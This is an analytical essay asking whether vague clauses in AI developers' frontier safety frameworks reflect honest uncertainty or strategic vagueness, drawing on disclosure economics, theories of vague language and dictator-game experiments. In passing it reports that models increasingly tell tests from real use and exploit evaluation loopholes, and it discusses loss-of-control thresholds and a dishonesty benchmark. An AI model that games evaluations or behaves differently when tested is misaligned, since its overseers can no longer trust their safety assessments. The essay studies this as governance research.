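# Telling honest uncertainty apart from strategic vagueness in AI safety commitments

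## Safety frameworks, their imprecise clauses and two ways to read them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model escaping its developer's control, and what it will do about the risks it finds. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the design is much the same. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of safety measures that a developer promises in advance to take once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

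METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing by then, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counts twelve developers in September 2026, which have published 43 different texts between them.

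The frameworks began as voluntary documents and are becoming legally binding. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places a similar duty on the companies that sign it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California's model. So the exact wording a company chooses for its framework now has legal consequences.

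### From a threshold to a pause

Most frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, stated safeguards must be in place.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, linked capability thresholds to required safeguards and to the steps Anthropic would take if it couldn't provide them. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level required two sets of safeguards. The deployed model had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) had to be safe from theft by criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements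 immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was not possible either, the company would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard.

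That last step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic removed this one when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under its own framework, G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, must similarly pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

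Applying this took judgment, although it looks mechanical on paper. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide how much help is significant, which models are comparable, and whether an interim measure gives the same assurance as the full one.

### Five forms of imprecision

The clauses that follow come from texts in force in December 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced.

The plainest form of imprecision is discretionary language, which leaves an action to the company's judgement. xAI opened its framework by announcing the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Some of those thresholds were exact numbers, but the wording left xAI free to decide whether to apply them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve documents against the practice of older high-risk industries and reports that most companies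 use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as a pause.

A framework can also attach a firm duty to an undefined threshold. Google DeepMind placed its cyberattack threshold at the point where a model gives enough assistance to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". An outsider can't tell from that phrase how much harm counts as severe. Magic, a small developer of coding models, set its threshold for the same danger at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities at least tenfold. People could disagree about how to measure that cost, but if they agreed on the measurement, they would agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

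Deferred specification means leaving a threshold or safeguard undefined for now and promising to define it later. Anthropic did this for cyberattacks in version 2.2 of its framework, which described the threshold and the safeguards as "not clear at present". Anthropic promised continuing assessments but could otherwise carry on without the definitions. OpenAI deferred the safeguards for models at its highest level, "Critical", but it must halt further development of such a model until it has specified them.

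A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework had a mild version, which let the company judge its security adequate if the measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar ability or risk. The clause named no rival, but the required level of security fell if other companies protected their models poorly. Stelling and colleagues find that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the field.

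All twelve frameworks also provide for updates, so a company can revise any of these clauses. OpenAI wrote of its Critical level that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level", so by its own account, its rules for the most dangerous models are provisional. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including two from April 2026. California's law requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, but as Zhu points out, the justification need not identify each commitment that changed. In this report, a weakening is a change that narrows a commitment, makes it conditional or turns a duty into an option. A silent revision is a material change that the company leaves out of its own account of its changes.

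### The uncertainty reading

On the uncertainty reading, a clause is imprecise because the company that wrote it does not know enough to make it precise. The companies explain their own frameworks this way. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they allow flexibility "at a time of nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess such risks. Google DeepMind expects its concrete security measures to "evolve substantially" because AI security is still an area of active research.

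There are good reasons to read imprecise clauses as honest uncertainty. A framework has to cover abilities that no model yet has, so developers cannot base its thresholds on past accidents as an aircraft regulator can. Reliable testing before release has also become harder, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A threshold tied to a test score would be unreliable for the same reasons.

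xAI's framework happens to show what can go wrong with a number. For the risk of losing control over a model, the company set a limit on MASK, a benchmark of whether a model under pressure lies about what it otherwise states to be true. The model must be dishonest in fewer than one case out of two. Anybody with the test results can check that promise. But a model that lies 49 times in a hundred would pass, and it is far from obvious that the score measures loss of control at all. Precision of this sort makes a company easier to hold to its word without making anyone much safer.

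Defenders of imprecise clauses also fear being tied to the wrong rule. Anthropic argued in its cyber clause that by the time models reach the relevant ability, evidence might show that a stricter standard is unnecessary, for example because cyber defenders use the same ability. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

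I think the argument applies only partly to companies, since a company can rewrite its framework far more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. If a company can easily revise a precise rule that turns out wrong, the rule does limited damage, which is a reason to write precise rules now. One could reply that such revisions are still hard to defend in public, because when a company loosens an exact promise, critics will accuse it of breaking its word, even if the promise was a mistake.

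Singer and colleagues favour letting developers design their own risk practices under SB 53 because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, but they want government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They treat the proper level of detail in a framework as an open question.

### The strategic reading

On the strategic reading, a clause is imprecise because the company that wrote it gains from not being held to a precise one. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue for this reading in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect that an honest estimate of total risk would scare off investors and lead lawmakers to ask whether the companies should exist. They conclude that the companies are under pressure to avoid such an estimate "in plausibly deniable ways", and that the gaps in the companies'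 frameworks are not accidental.

Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues' best argument is that poor understanding calls for a wide estimate rather than none. In their view, Anthropic could have justified leaving persuasion out by stating that the risk was below a certain percentage, but not by saying that the ability was poorly understood. They point to NASA, which publishes estimates of catastrophic failure along with the levels of risk at which it would stop. They reject the objection that critics would attack any number a company gave, because the purpose of publishing the number is to let people challenge it.

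The disagreement depends on whether a rough figure for an unprecedented danger would carry information. If it would, something other than ignorance must explain its absence, but if it would be noise, no explanation is needed. The inference from incentive is also limited, because it shows that companies would profit from vagueness, not that anyone drafted a clause for that reason. The essay also comes from people who believe that superintelligence built at the present level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they start from a low opinion of every framework that permits the work to continue.

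Critics have two more specific complaints. The first is that vague wording leaves room for motivated judgement by people with a stake in the outcome. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model and may accept any remaining risk. The second complaint is that vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. An outsider needs a fixed standard to compare the conduct with, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that the present commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. Even a clear clause may go unchecked. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general.

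Stelling and colleagues object to the effect of discretion, whatever the motive for it. They do not hold the strategic reading, and they grant that discretion "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty".

### Explanations that fit neither reading neatly

If every company would accept a strict rule that bound all of them, but none would accept one that bound it alone, then vague clauses result from a collective-action problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, describes how rivals can undercut a laboratory that spends money on safety, so that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A company in this position gains from imprecision, as it does on the strategic reading, but it would give up that gain if its rivals did the same. Google DeepMind came close to stating this position when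 it recommended a high level of security for models that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, and added that the whole field would have to adopt it.

Legal caution is probably an underrated explanation for imprecise wording. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and what counts as a violation is still unclear. A lawyer therefore has good reason to change "will" to "may", even if the company fully intends to follow through. The wording then understates the company's intention, which is the opposite of what critics suspect. Fear of this law can explain recent drafting much better than older clauses. Anthropic's undefined cyber threshold, for example, was in a text from May 2025, and the governor signed the law that September.

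A vague clause can also come from sincere but self-serving judgement, which experimenters can study in the laboratory. The drafter may honestly believe that the science is too young for a number, and may believe it more readily because a number would be inconvenient. The clause then favours the company even though nobody has lied. Organisations can produce a similar result without any one person being biased. Zhu borrows the term "structural secrecy" from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It describes work so divided among specialists that nobody sees how far the organisation has drifted from its own rules. Zhu contrasts this with "decoupling", where an organisation keeps the formal structure it displays separate from what it does. Zhu uses the two ideas to explain incomplete change logs, but either could also explain a vague clause. Structural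 secrecy is compatible with complete good faith, while decoupling is closer to the strategic reading.

A single clause can have several of these causes at once. Google DeepMind's clause on matching the security of other models could have four: security research is unsettled, strong security is expensive when rivals go without it, a relative standard is harder to breach than an absolute one, and the people who judged that standard adequate may have been glad to do so. An explanation that holds for one clause may not hold for the next. Ignorance about future cyberattacks is a fair reason to leave a threshold open, but a poor reason to leave it unclear who can veto a release.

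So the useful question for each clause is how much each cause contributes, and evidence can only shift the balance between them. A likelihood ratio measures that shift. It is the probability of an observation under one reading divided by its probability under the other. If companies that lack knowledge would write a clause twice as often as companies that want room to manoeuvre, finding the clause favours the uncertainty reading by two to one. If both would write it equally often, the ratio is one and the clause is not evidence for either reading.

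## What each reading predicts

An observation helps decide between the two readings only if it is much more likely under one than under the other, and many of the statements quoted in this dispute are about equally likely under both. A company will explain that the science is young whether it doesn't know where to put a threshold or knows and would rather not commit itself. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three appeals for more evidence and invite the reader to guess who made them. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. It is hard to tell which is which. Casper and colleagues offer this as a warning, since industries have used such appeals to delay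 regulation until long after it was needed. But honest researchers in young fields make the same appeals, so the words alone are weak evidence of motive.

### Working out the odds

Under Bayes' rule, a reader's odds after an observation should equal their odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds between the strategic reading and the uncertainty reading of a company's framework. (All the probabilities here are invented.) The company then weakens a commitment and leaves the change out of its change log. The reader thinks a company that wants room to manoeuvre would do this with probability 0.6, and an honestly uncertain company with probability 0.2, perhaps through carelessness. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 for the strategic reading, which is a probability of 75%.

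Some months later, the company cannot tell from its tests whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. It applies the stronger safeguards anyway, at real expense. The reader gives this decision a probability of 0.3 under the strategic reading and 0.7 under the uncertainty reading. The odds fall to 3 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, and the probability of the strategic reading falls to 56%, close to its value before the two observations.

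That second step depends on the precaution being expensive. If it had cost nothing, a company with something to hide would have been just as likely to take it as a company with nothing to hide, and the ratio would have been one.

Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose discretionary language has a probability of 0.9 under the strategic reading and 0.8 under the uncertainty reading, a ratio of 1.125. Ten independent observations of that kind would move even odds to more than 3 to 1 in favor of the strategic reading. But ten uses of "may consider" by the same lawyer in one document are much closer to a single observation, so multiplying by the ratio for each use would produce far too much confidence.

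The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A reader who began at 1 to 4 against the strategic reading would end this example at about 1 to 3 against it. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the company. When a clause is vague because of both honest uncertainty and strategy, the odds are a judgement about which contributed more.

### When silence means concealment

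Economists have modeled a closely related problem, in which an audience hears nothing and has to work out whether the other party doesn't know or won't say. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings.

Silence is a puzzle because, in the simplest theory, nobody gains from it. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain this with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grade. Once they have, the average of the silent students drops to 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs. This process, which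 economists call unravelling, continues until everybody has revealed their grade.

Dye answered that some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for them.

A simple numerical version shows how well they can hide. Let a company's private information be a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and higher values better for the company. For an AI developer, x might be how safe its newest model looks in its own tests. The company knows x with probability p. If it knows x, it can publish the true value or keep quiet; otherwise it can only keep quiet. The public forms its best estimate of x, and the company wants that estimate to be high.

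A company that knows x will publish when x is above the estimate that silence would earn. Call that cutoff t. The silent companies then fall into two groups. The ignorant ones make up a share 1 − p of all companies, and their x averages 1/2. The ones in hiding make up a share pt, and their x averages t/2. The public's estimate for a silent company is the average over both groups, and it must equal t, because a company exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way:

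t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The share of silent companies that are hiding something is pt / [(1 − p) + pt], which simplifies to 1 − √(1 − p) when we substitute the value of t.

| Probability p that the company knows | Cutoff t | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
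|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

You can check the middle row by counting. Out of 100 companies, 25 don't know their x and 75 do. Of those 75, the lowest third, or 25 companies, hide their value. So 50 companies are silent, and half of them are hiding their x.

The same silence therefore becomes more suspicious as the science matures. If a company has an even chance each year of finding out what it needs to know, p is 0.5 after one year and 0.75 after two. If we apply the formula to each year separately, the share of silent companies that are hiding what they know is 29% in the first year, 50% in the second, 65% in the third and 75% in the fourth. "We do not yet know how to define this threshold" can be a good explanation in 2023 and a poor one in 2026.

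In this model, though, silence should always make the public think it somewhat less likely that the company knows, because every ignorant company is silent and only some of the knowing ones are. At p = 0.75, a company that knows is one third as likely to be silent as one that doesn't. The suspicion comes from how likely a company in that position was to know in the first place. Anyone who wants to argue that a vague clause conceals something should therefore focus mainly on showing that the company had the knowledge. For instance, Magic's published threshold for cyberattacks, a tenfold cost reduction, makes it harder for a rival to claim that nobody could write down a number for that danger.

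A rise in p has two opposing effects. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, with the cutoff held fixed, silence is more likely to be concealment when the sender is better informed. But as the audience grows more suspicious, more of the companies that know decide to speak, and the cutoff falls from 0.41 to 0.09 in the table. With evenly spread values, the first effect is stronger throughout.

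A company's reputation also changes the numbers. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) distinguishes a "candid" policy of publishing whatever the firm learns from a "sparing" policy of publishing only news above the cutoff. If the public believes that companies follow the sparing policy only half the time, the share of silent companies that are hiding what they know at p = 0.75 falls from 50% to about 37%. A developer that has published embarrassing test results before is therefore somewhat more believable when it says that it doesn't know.

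### Where the model stops short

The model covers facts that a company can prove by publishing them. A safety commitment is a promise about future conduct, which nobody can verify when the company makes it. A company may write an exact clause that it doesn't intend to keep, and the model doesn't cover that case. Dye's result applies best to the knowledge behind a clause, such as test results or an internal estimate of where a threshold should lie. A vague clause also conveys some information, so it isn't quite equivalent to silence.

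Some companies know a great deal and stay quiet for a third reason: publishing would harm them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) builds a general model in which each sender has a private cost of disclosure, and ignorance is the special case of an infinite cost. These costs include the risk of litigation and the value of the information to competitors. Suppose that every company knows its x, that values are evenly spread, and that publishing costs 0.1. Every company below 0.2 then stays silent, and the public estimates its x at 0.1. A company at 0.15 could raise that estimate by 0.05 if it published, but this gain is smaller than the cost.

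This matters for safety frameworks because Dye excluded "proprietary" information, meaning anything whose release could alter the firm's future earnings. Disclosing the threshold at which a company must stop training a model could do that, especially once SB 53 attaches fines to it. So a company may withhold its exact internal threshold on legal advice, or because the details would help somebody build a weapon. That is still concealment, but it isn't evidence that the company plans to ignore the threshold.

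Real managers also publish bad news more often than standard disclosure models can explain, according to Smith, who suggests that some want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they delay. *Not Only What But also When* models a manager who chooses both whether and when to speak. In that model, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably. Lateness alone therefore does not make a definition suspect, though a long silence may justify suspicion.

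*Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models a manager who chooses how hard to look for information. As months pass without news, investors suspect that the manager is hiding something, and the share price drifts down. A manager who knows nothing eventually starts paying for research in the hope of finding good news to publish, but one who already has bad news has no reason to search further. We should therefore expect an honest company under suspicion to try to learn more.

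### Doubt without vague wording

A statement can contain little information and still be precise, which weakens the assumption behind the uncertainty reading that a company will write vaguely when it does not know enough. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, gives the example of a person's height. Unlike "tall", "above six feet" marks out a definite set of people, even though it conveys less than "six foot two".

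Lipman asks whether vague words could ever help two people who want the same thing. One sees a person's height and chooses a word, and the other hears the word and acts on it. He calls the word vague if the speaker applies it partly at random, so that the same height is sometimes "tall" and sometimes not. The result of random use is an average of the results of several fixed rules, and at least one of those rules must do as well as the average. So vagueness never beats the best precise language, even if the speaker has only a few words.

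Lipman argues that the proof still holds if the speaker did not see the height clearly, because it then applies to the speaker's beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a man is over six feet can say exactly that. If doubt alone cannot make vague words better than precise ones, a vague text needs another explanation. One candidate is a conflict of interest, which Lipman excludes at the outset because a speaker with different aims may want to hide something.

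The other possible explanation is that people do not think in exact probabilities. Lipman thinks vague words are plainly useful, and he takes his theorem as a sign that standard models leave something out. He suggests that people "have a vague view of the world". This may be even truer of a company, where ten managers can each have a different opinion about a risk and "severe" may be the only word they will all accept.

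*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) defends vague words more directly. In its example, a speaker is 64% sure that 40 people came to an event, thinks 30 and 50 possible at 16% each, and gives 1% each to 10, 20, 60 and 70. The safest precise statement is "between 10 and 70", but it leaves the listener thinking all seven numbers are equally likely. "Around 40" leaves the listener thinking 40 is the most likely number and those on either side are less likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's, is 0.65 for "around 40" and 0.89 for "between 10 and 70". Lower is closer, so the vague phrase conveys the speaker's uncertainty more accurately.

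This result depends on leaving out statements with explicit probabilities, which Égré and Spector consider too cumbersome for ordinary speech. That is a good reason to omit them in conversation, but a poor excuse in a policy that a company spends months drafting and that has room for a table of probabilities. Their example also gives a standard for judging vague clauses, which is whether a reader can infer the company's best guess. A reader can do this with "around a tenfold cost reduction" but not with "severe", unless the policy gives a scale.

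In a framework, a company also has to state what it will do, and it can decide that without first settling the facts. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain can still decide to take an umbrella whenever the forecast is unclear. Similarly, an honestly uncertain company can be exact about its own conduct in several ways.

A commitment can express uncertainty as a probability. For example, a developer could write, "We put the chance that this model would significantly help a novice to build a biological weapon at between 5% and 20%, and we will not release a model above 10%." The range is wide, but a reader can compare it with the next one the developer publishes.

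The range in that example could straddle the limit, so the company also needs a default action for inconclusive tests. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a cautious default, which is to place systems in a higher safety level until testing methods are more robust, even if their estimated risk is below the usual threshold for that level.

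A company can also adopt a provisional number with an expiry date, such as a threshold set at a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs until the end of next year. The number matters less than what happens when it expires. If the threshold lapses, the company gains by missing the deadline. If it drops to fivefold until the company publishes a replacement, delay leaves the company with a stricter threshold. OpenAI's clause on its Critical level similarly penalizes delay, but Anthropic's cyber clause from May 2025 did not.

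Finally, the framework can specify which person decides when everything else is unclear and whose objection is enough to stop a release. None of that depends on progress in biology or computer security.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which Kasirzadeh examines, combined precise figures with open doubt. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it required new tests whenever the computing power used in training had grown fourfold. In the same policy, Anthropic called such evaluations "fundamentally difficult" and left its fourth safety level for later. The company could say how often it would test without knowing what the tests would find. But exact figures don't guarantee good faith. Kasirzadeh objects that nobody had rigorously justified the numbers, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its own system in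 a lower risk class.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about laws. They separate rules on what developers may do with their systems, which are like a ban on an ingredient, from rules on the process developers must follow, which are like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that lack of knowledge is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules produce the missing knowledge, though it may be a reason to delay a ban.

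### The risk of a precise mistake

Defenders of vague clauses can accept all of this and still fear committing to the wrong rule. Lipman describes the same worry in contracts, where people write "taking appropriate care" or "with all due speed" to avoid being trapped by circumstances they cannot yet imagine. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic makes a related case against rigid safety commitments.

An expiry date limits the damage from a wrong rule but doesn't remove it. A company might pause for three months under a threshold that turns out to measure nothing, and lose its lead to a less careful rival before anyone can revise the text. Drafters also can't write a default for a situation nobody has thought of.

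Contract lawyers tolerate vague terms partly because of who interprets them. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract* describes the choice between precise and vague terms as a choice about who picks the evidence of performance, and when. The parties pick it in advance if they write a precise term, but if they write one like "reasonable care", a court picks it at trial after each side has argued for its own version. The vague term therefore lets a court, which is independent of both parties, use what has been learned since the signing.

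In a voluntary safety framework, the company that made the promise usually decides what "severe" or "appropriate" meant, with the benefit of hindsight but no independent judge. The contract argument is much stronger for a framework that lets an outside body interpret its open terms, and it may become stronger in California if courts begin to interpret frameworks under SB 53. A company that wants flexibility only because it worries about unforeseen events should have little objection to an outside interpreter. If it also insists on being the only one to interpret its vague terms, uncertainty about the future doesn't explain that demand.

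### Predictions that differ

The table sets out what each reading leads one to expect. The last column gives the main reason why the observation might mislead.

| Observation | Uncertainty reading | Strategic reading | What blurs the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of precision | Exact on procedure (who decides, when tests happen, what follows an unclear result), vague on future abilities | Vague wherever a clear rule could cost money or time, including on procedure | Thresholds are both the hardest clauses to define and the most expensive to keep |
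| Direction and disclosure of revisions | Changes in no predictable direction, all listed in the company's own account | Mostly weakenings, especially as models approach a threshold, with some silent revisions | Early rules may have been too strict, and change logs may be careless |
| Arrival of promised detail | Detail arrives as research allows, or the company explains what is still missing | Detail slips until models have passed the point where it would have mattered | Research can be slow for everyone |
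| Conduct under doubt | The company treats an unclear result as a reason for caution and pays for it | The company treats an unclear result as permission to proceed | A company under close scrutiny may take precautions for show |
| Private against public precision | Internal documents are as unsure as the published text | Internal documents contain estimates or limits that the published text leaves out | Lawyers and security staff may have good reasons to keep a number private |
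| Effort to learn | The company pays for tests that could settle the question against it | The company avoids or postpones tests that could trigger a duty | Many tests have commercial uses as well |

The rows may support different readings. A sincere but self-serving drafter would leave private papers that look honest and a series of revisions that looks strategic. Structural secrecy inside a large company could produce unannounced revisions alongside generous spending on research. A mixed pattern like this is more informative than a simple verdict for one side because it suggests which remedy would work.

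Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones for AI policy, including a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague". Existing reports arguably meet them already, but someone who wanted to delay could say the work had hardly begun. A company's promise to give details later can be impossible to test for the same reason, if the company doesn't say what would count as keeping it.

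### Acting on a reading

A regulator that accepts the uncertainty reading should help companies learn. It can pay for better tests, share what government laboratories know about weapons, and let companies revise a provisional threshold without punishment if they explain why. An employee who accepts the same reading can do the most good by running the missing experiments and drafting the definitions.

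If the vagueness is strategic, more research will not make the clauses clearer, because the company could already have written them clearly. The regulator needs minimum requirements for wording, access to internal records, and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from vagueness. The employee should ask for decisions and their reasons in writing, object on the record, and be ready to go to a regulator.

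Mistakes in the two directions do different kinds of harm. A regulator that treats an honest company as a strategic one teaches it to admit less doubt next time. The company may also meet a demand for precision with a number that is easy to check but measures little. xAI's limit on dishonest answers may be such a number. Mandatory disclosure could also reduce how much companies learn. In Lee and Marinovic's model, a manager who must reveal everything by a fixed date stops looking for information shortly before that date. A regulator can avoid this by requiring companies to run tests, not only to publish whatever they have found.

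A regulator that treats a strategic company as an honest one loses time waiting for definitions that the company does not want to write. Meanwhile, models pass the point where the safeguards should have applied. If the framework covers a danger that could kill thousands of people, the regulator may have no chance to correct the error.

How sure someone needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Treating a company as strategic has the lower expected harm when the odds of the strategic reading exceed the harm of mistaken suspicion divided by the harm of mistaken trust. If mistaken trust is four times as harmful, the regulator should act at any odds above 1 to 4, and the reader who ended at 1.3 to 1 is well past that point. For an employee, mistaken suspicion may be the worse error. An employee who accuses honest colleagues can lose their trust and a career, and might reasonably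 want odds of 2 to 1 or more before going outside the company. But an employee can often see whether the company already has the number it claims nobody can supply.

Some measures are worth taking before anyone knows whether a company is honestly uncertain or strategically vague. The company could set a deadline for each missing definition, default to caution when tests are inconclusive, and name a person who can stop a release. These measures would be a fairly small burden on an honestly uncertain company, since none requires knowledge it lacks, but they would remove much of what a strategic company gains from vague wording.

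## Experiments on how people use and interpret vague language

In the disclosure models, people who withhold information know they are withholding it, and their audience draws the right conclusion on average. Laboratory experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. People who face an unknown risk often judge it in whatever way suits them, and many readers trust vague statements too much.

### Sincere but convenient beliefs

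Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player (the "dictator") decides how to split money with a second player who has no say. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) gave dictators a choice between a fairly equal split and a less generous one that also made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery. Dictators chose the less generous split more often when they didn't know the lottery's odds than when they knew the chance was 50%.

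This is surprising because people usually dislike unknown odds (economists call this ambiguity aversion). Dictators who disliked unknown odds on the recipient's behalf would have chosen the unfair split less often.

The dictators who used the unknown odds as an excuse probably believed it. In an earlier working paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber (2005) report that dictators took a favorable view of the unknown odds even when they could earn money by being accurate. Someone who was only pretending would have given the accurate answer and taken the money, unless looking fair was worth more to them than the payment.

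The bias disappeared when the experiment held dictators to the attitude they'd had before they stood to gain from a different one. A company could use the same method by having its staff write down what "significant" help with a weapon would look like before it has a model whose release depends on the answer. If the company later adopted a much looser interpretation, it would have to explain what had changed.

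It is less clear whether unknown odds excuse selfishness more than known odds do. Muharam's bachelor's thesis on this question contrasts Haisley and Weber's result with a 2018 study by Garcia, Massoni and Villeval that did not find the same difference between the two. If known risks excuse selfishness equally well, replacing a vague threshold with an exact probability would leave some of the temptation in place.

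People can also hold self-serving beliefs about each other. Di Tella describes a "corruption game" in which the recipient could accept a side payment that shrank the total sum. Dictators who could take a larger share of the recipient's tokens took more, and they were also more likely to say they believed the recipient had accepted the payment. How much they could take was not evidence of what the recipient had done, so the belief looks like an excuse. A competitor clause creates a similar temptation, because a company that would benefit from relaxing its safeguards may also judge how careful its rivals are.

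Some of the bias may come from where people look. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions*, a news report on an eye-tracking study, describes participants who had to report the number on the die nearest a target. Some earned more for reporting a higher number, even if it was wrong. If the second-nearest die showed a higher number, they looked longer at it and less at the correct die, and the higher number influenced their reports. An evaluation team that spends more time on reassuring test results than on worrying ones could similarly reach a comfortable conclusion without meaning to mislead anyone.

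People also avoid information that would make a selfish choice harder to justify. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), dictators (the players who choose how much each player is paid) could avoid learning, for free, how their choice affected the other player's payment. Many chose to stay ignorant, and fair behavior became less common. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed this in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations. A company's uncertainty can therefore be real but partly chosen. In that case, interpreting a vague commitment as honest uncertainty correctly describes what the company knows but doesn't explain why it doesn't know more.

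Shared decisions give people another excuse to act selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog, describes a second test by Dana and colleagues. A dictator could take $6 and leave $1 for somebody else, or take $5 and leave $5. Most chose the equal split. But when two dictators decided together and the unequal split required both to choose it, each was much more likely to do so. Nobody could single out either one for blame. Researchers, lawyers and executives all work on a safety framework, so they are in a similar position.

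Working in a group may also make a bias harder to notice. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical essay on these experiments, people can keep a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. A company whose staff all think alike may judge worse than any of them would alone, though having internal critics gives some protection.

This makes sincerity weaker evidence than it seems. If a researcher at an AI company says in private that the science is too immature to support a specific number, and clearly believes it, that is evidence against deliberate vagueness. But it does little to show whether the belief comes from honest uncertainty or self-serving judgement, because the researcher would say the same thing in either case.

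### Choosing to be vague

*Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, reports an experiment in which senders could disclose all or part of what they knew. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the reader's, and were deliberately vague when they didn't. In this setting, a vague message is good evidence of a conflict of interest. But every sender had exact information to report, and an honestly uncertain company may not.

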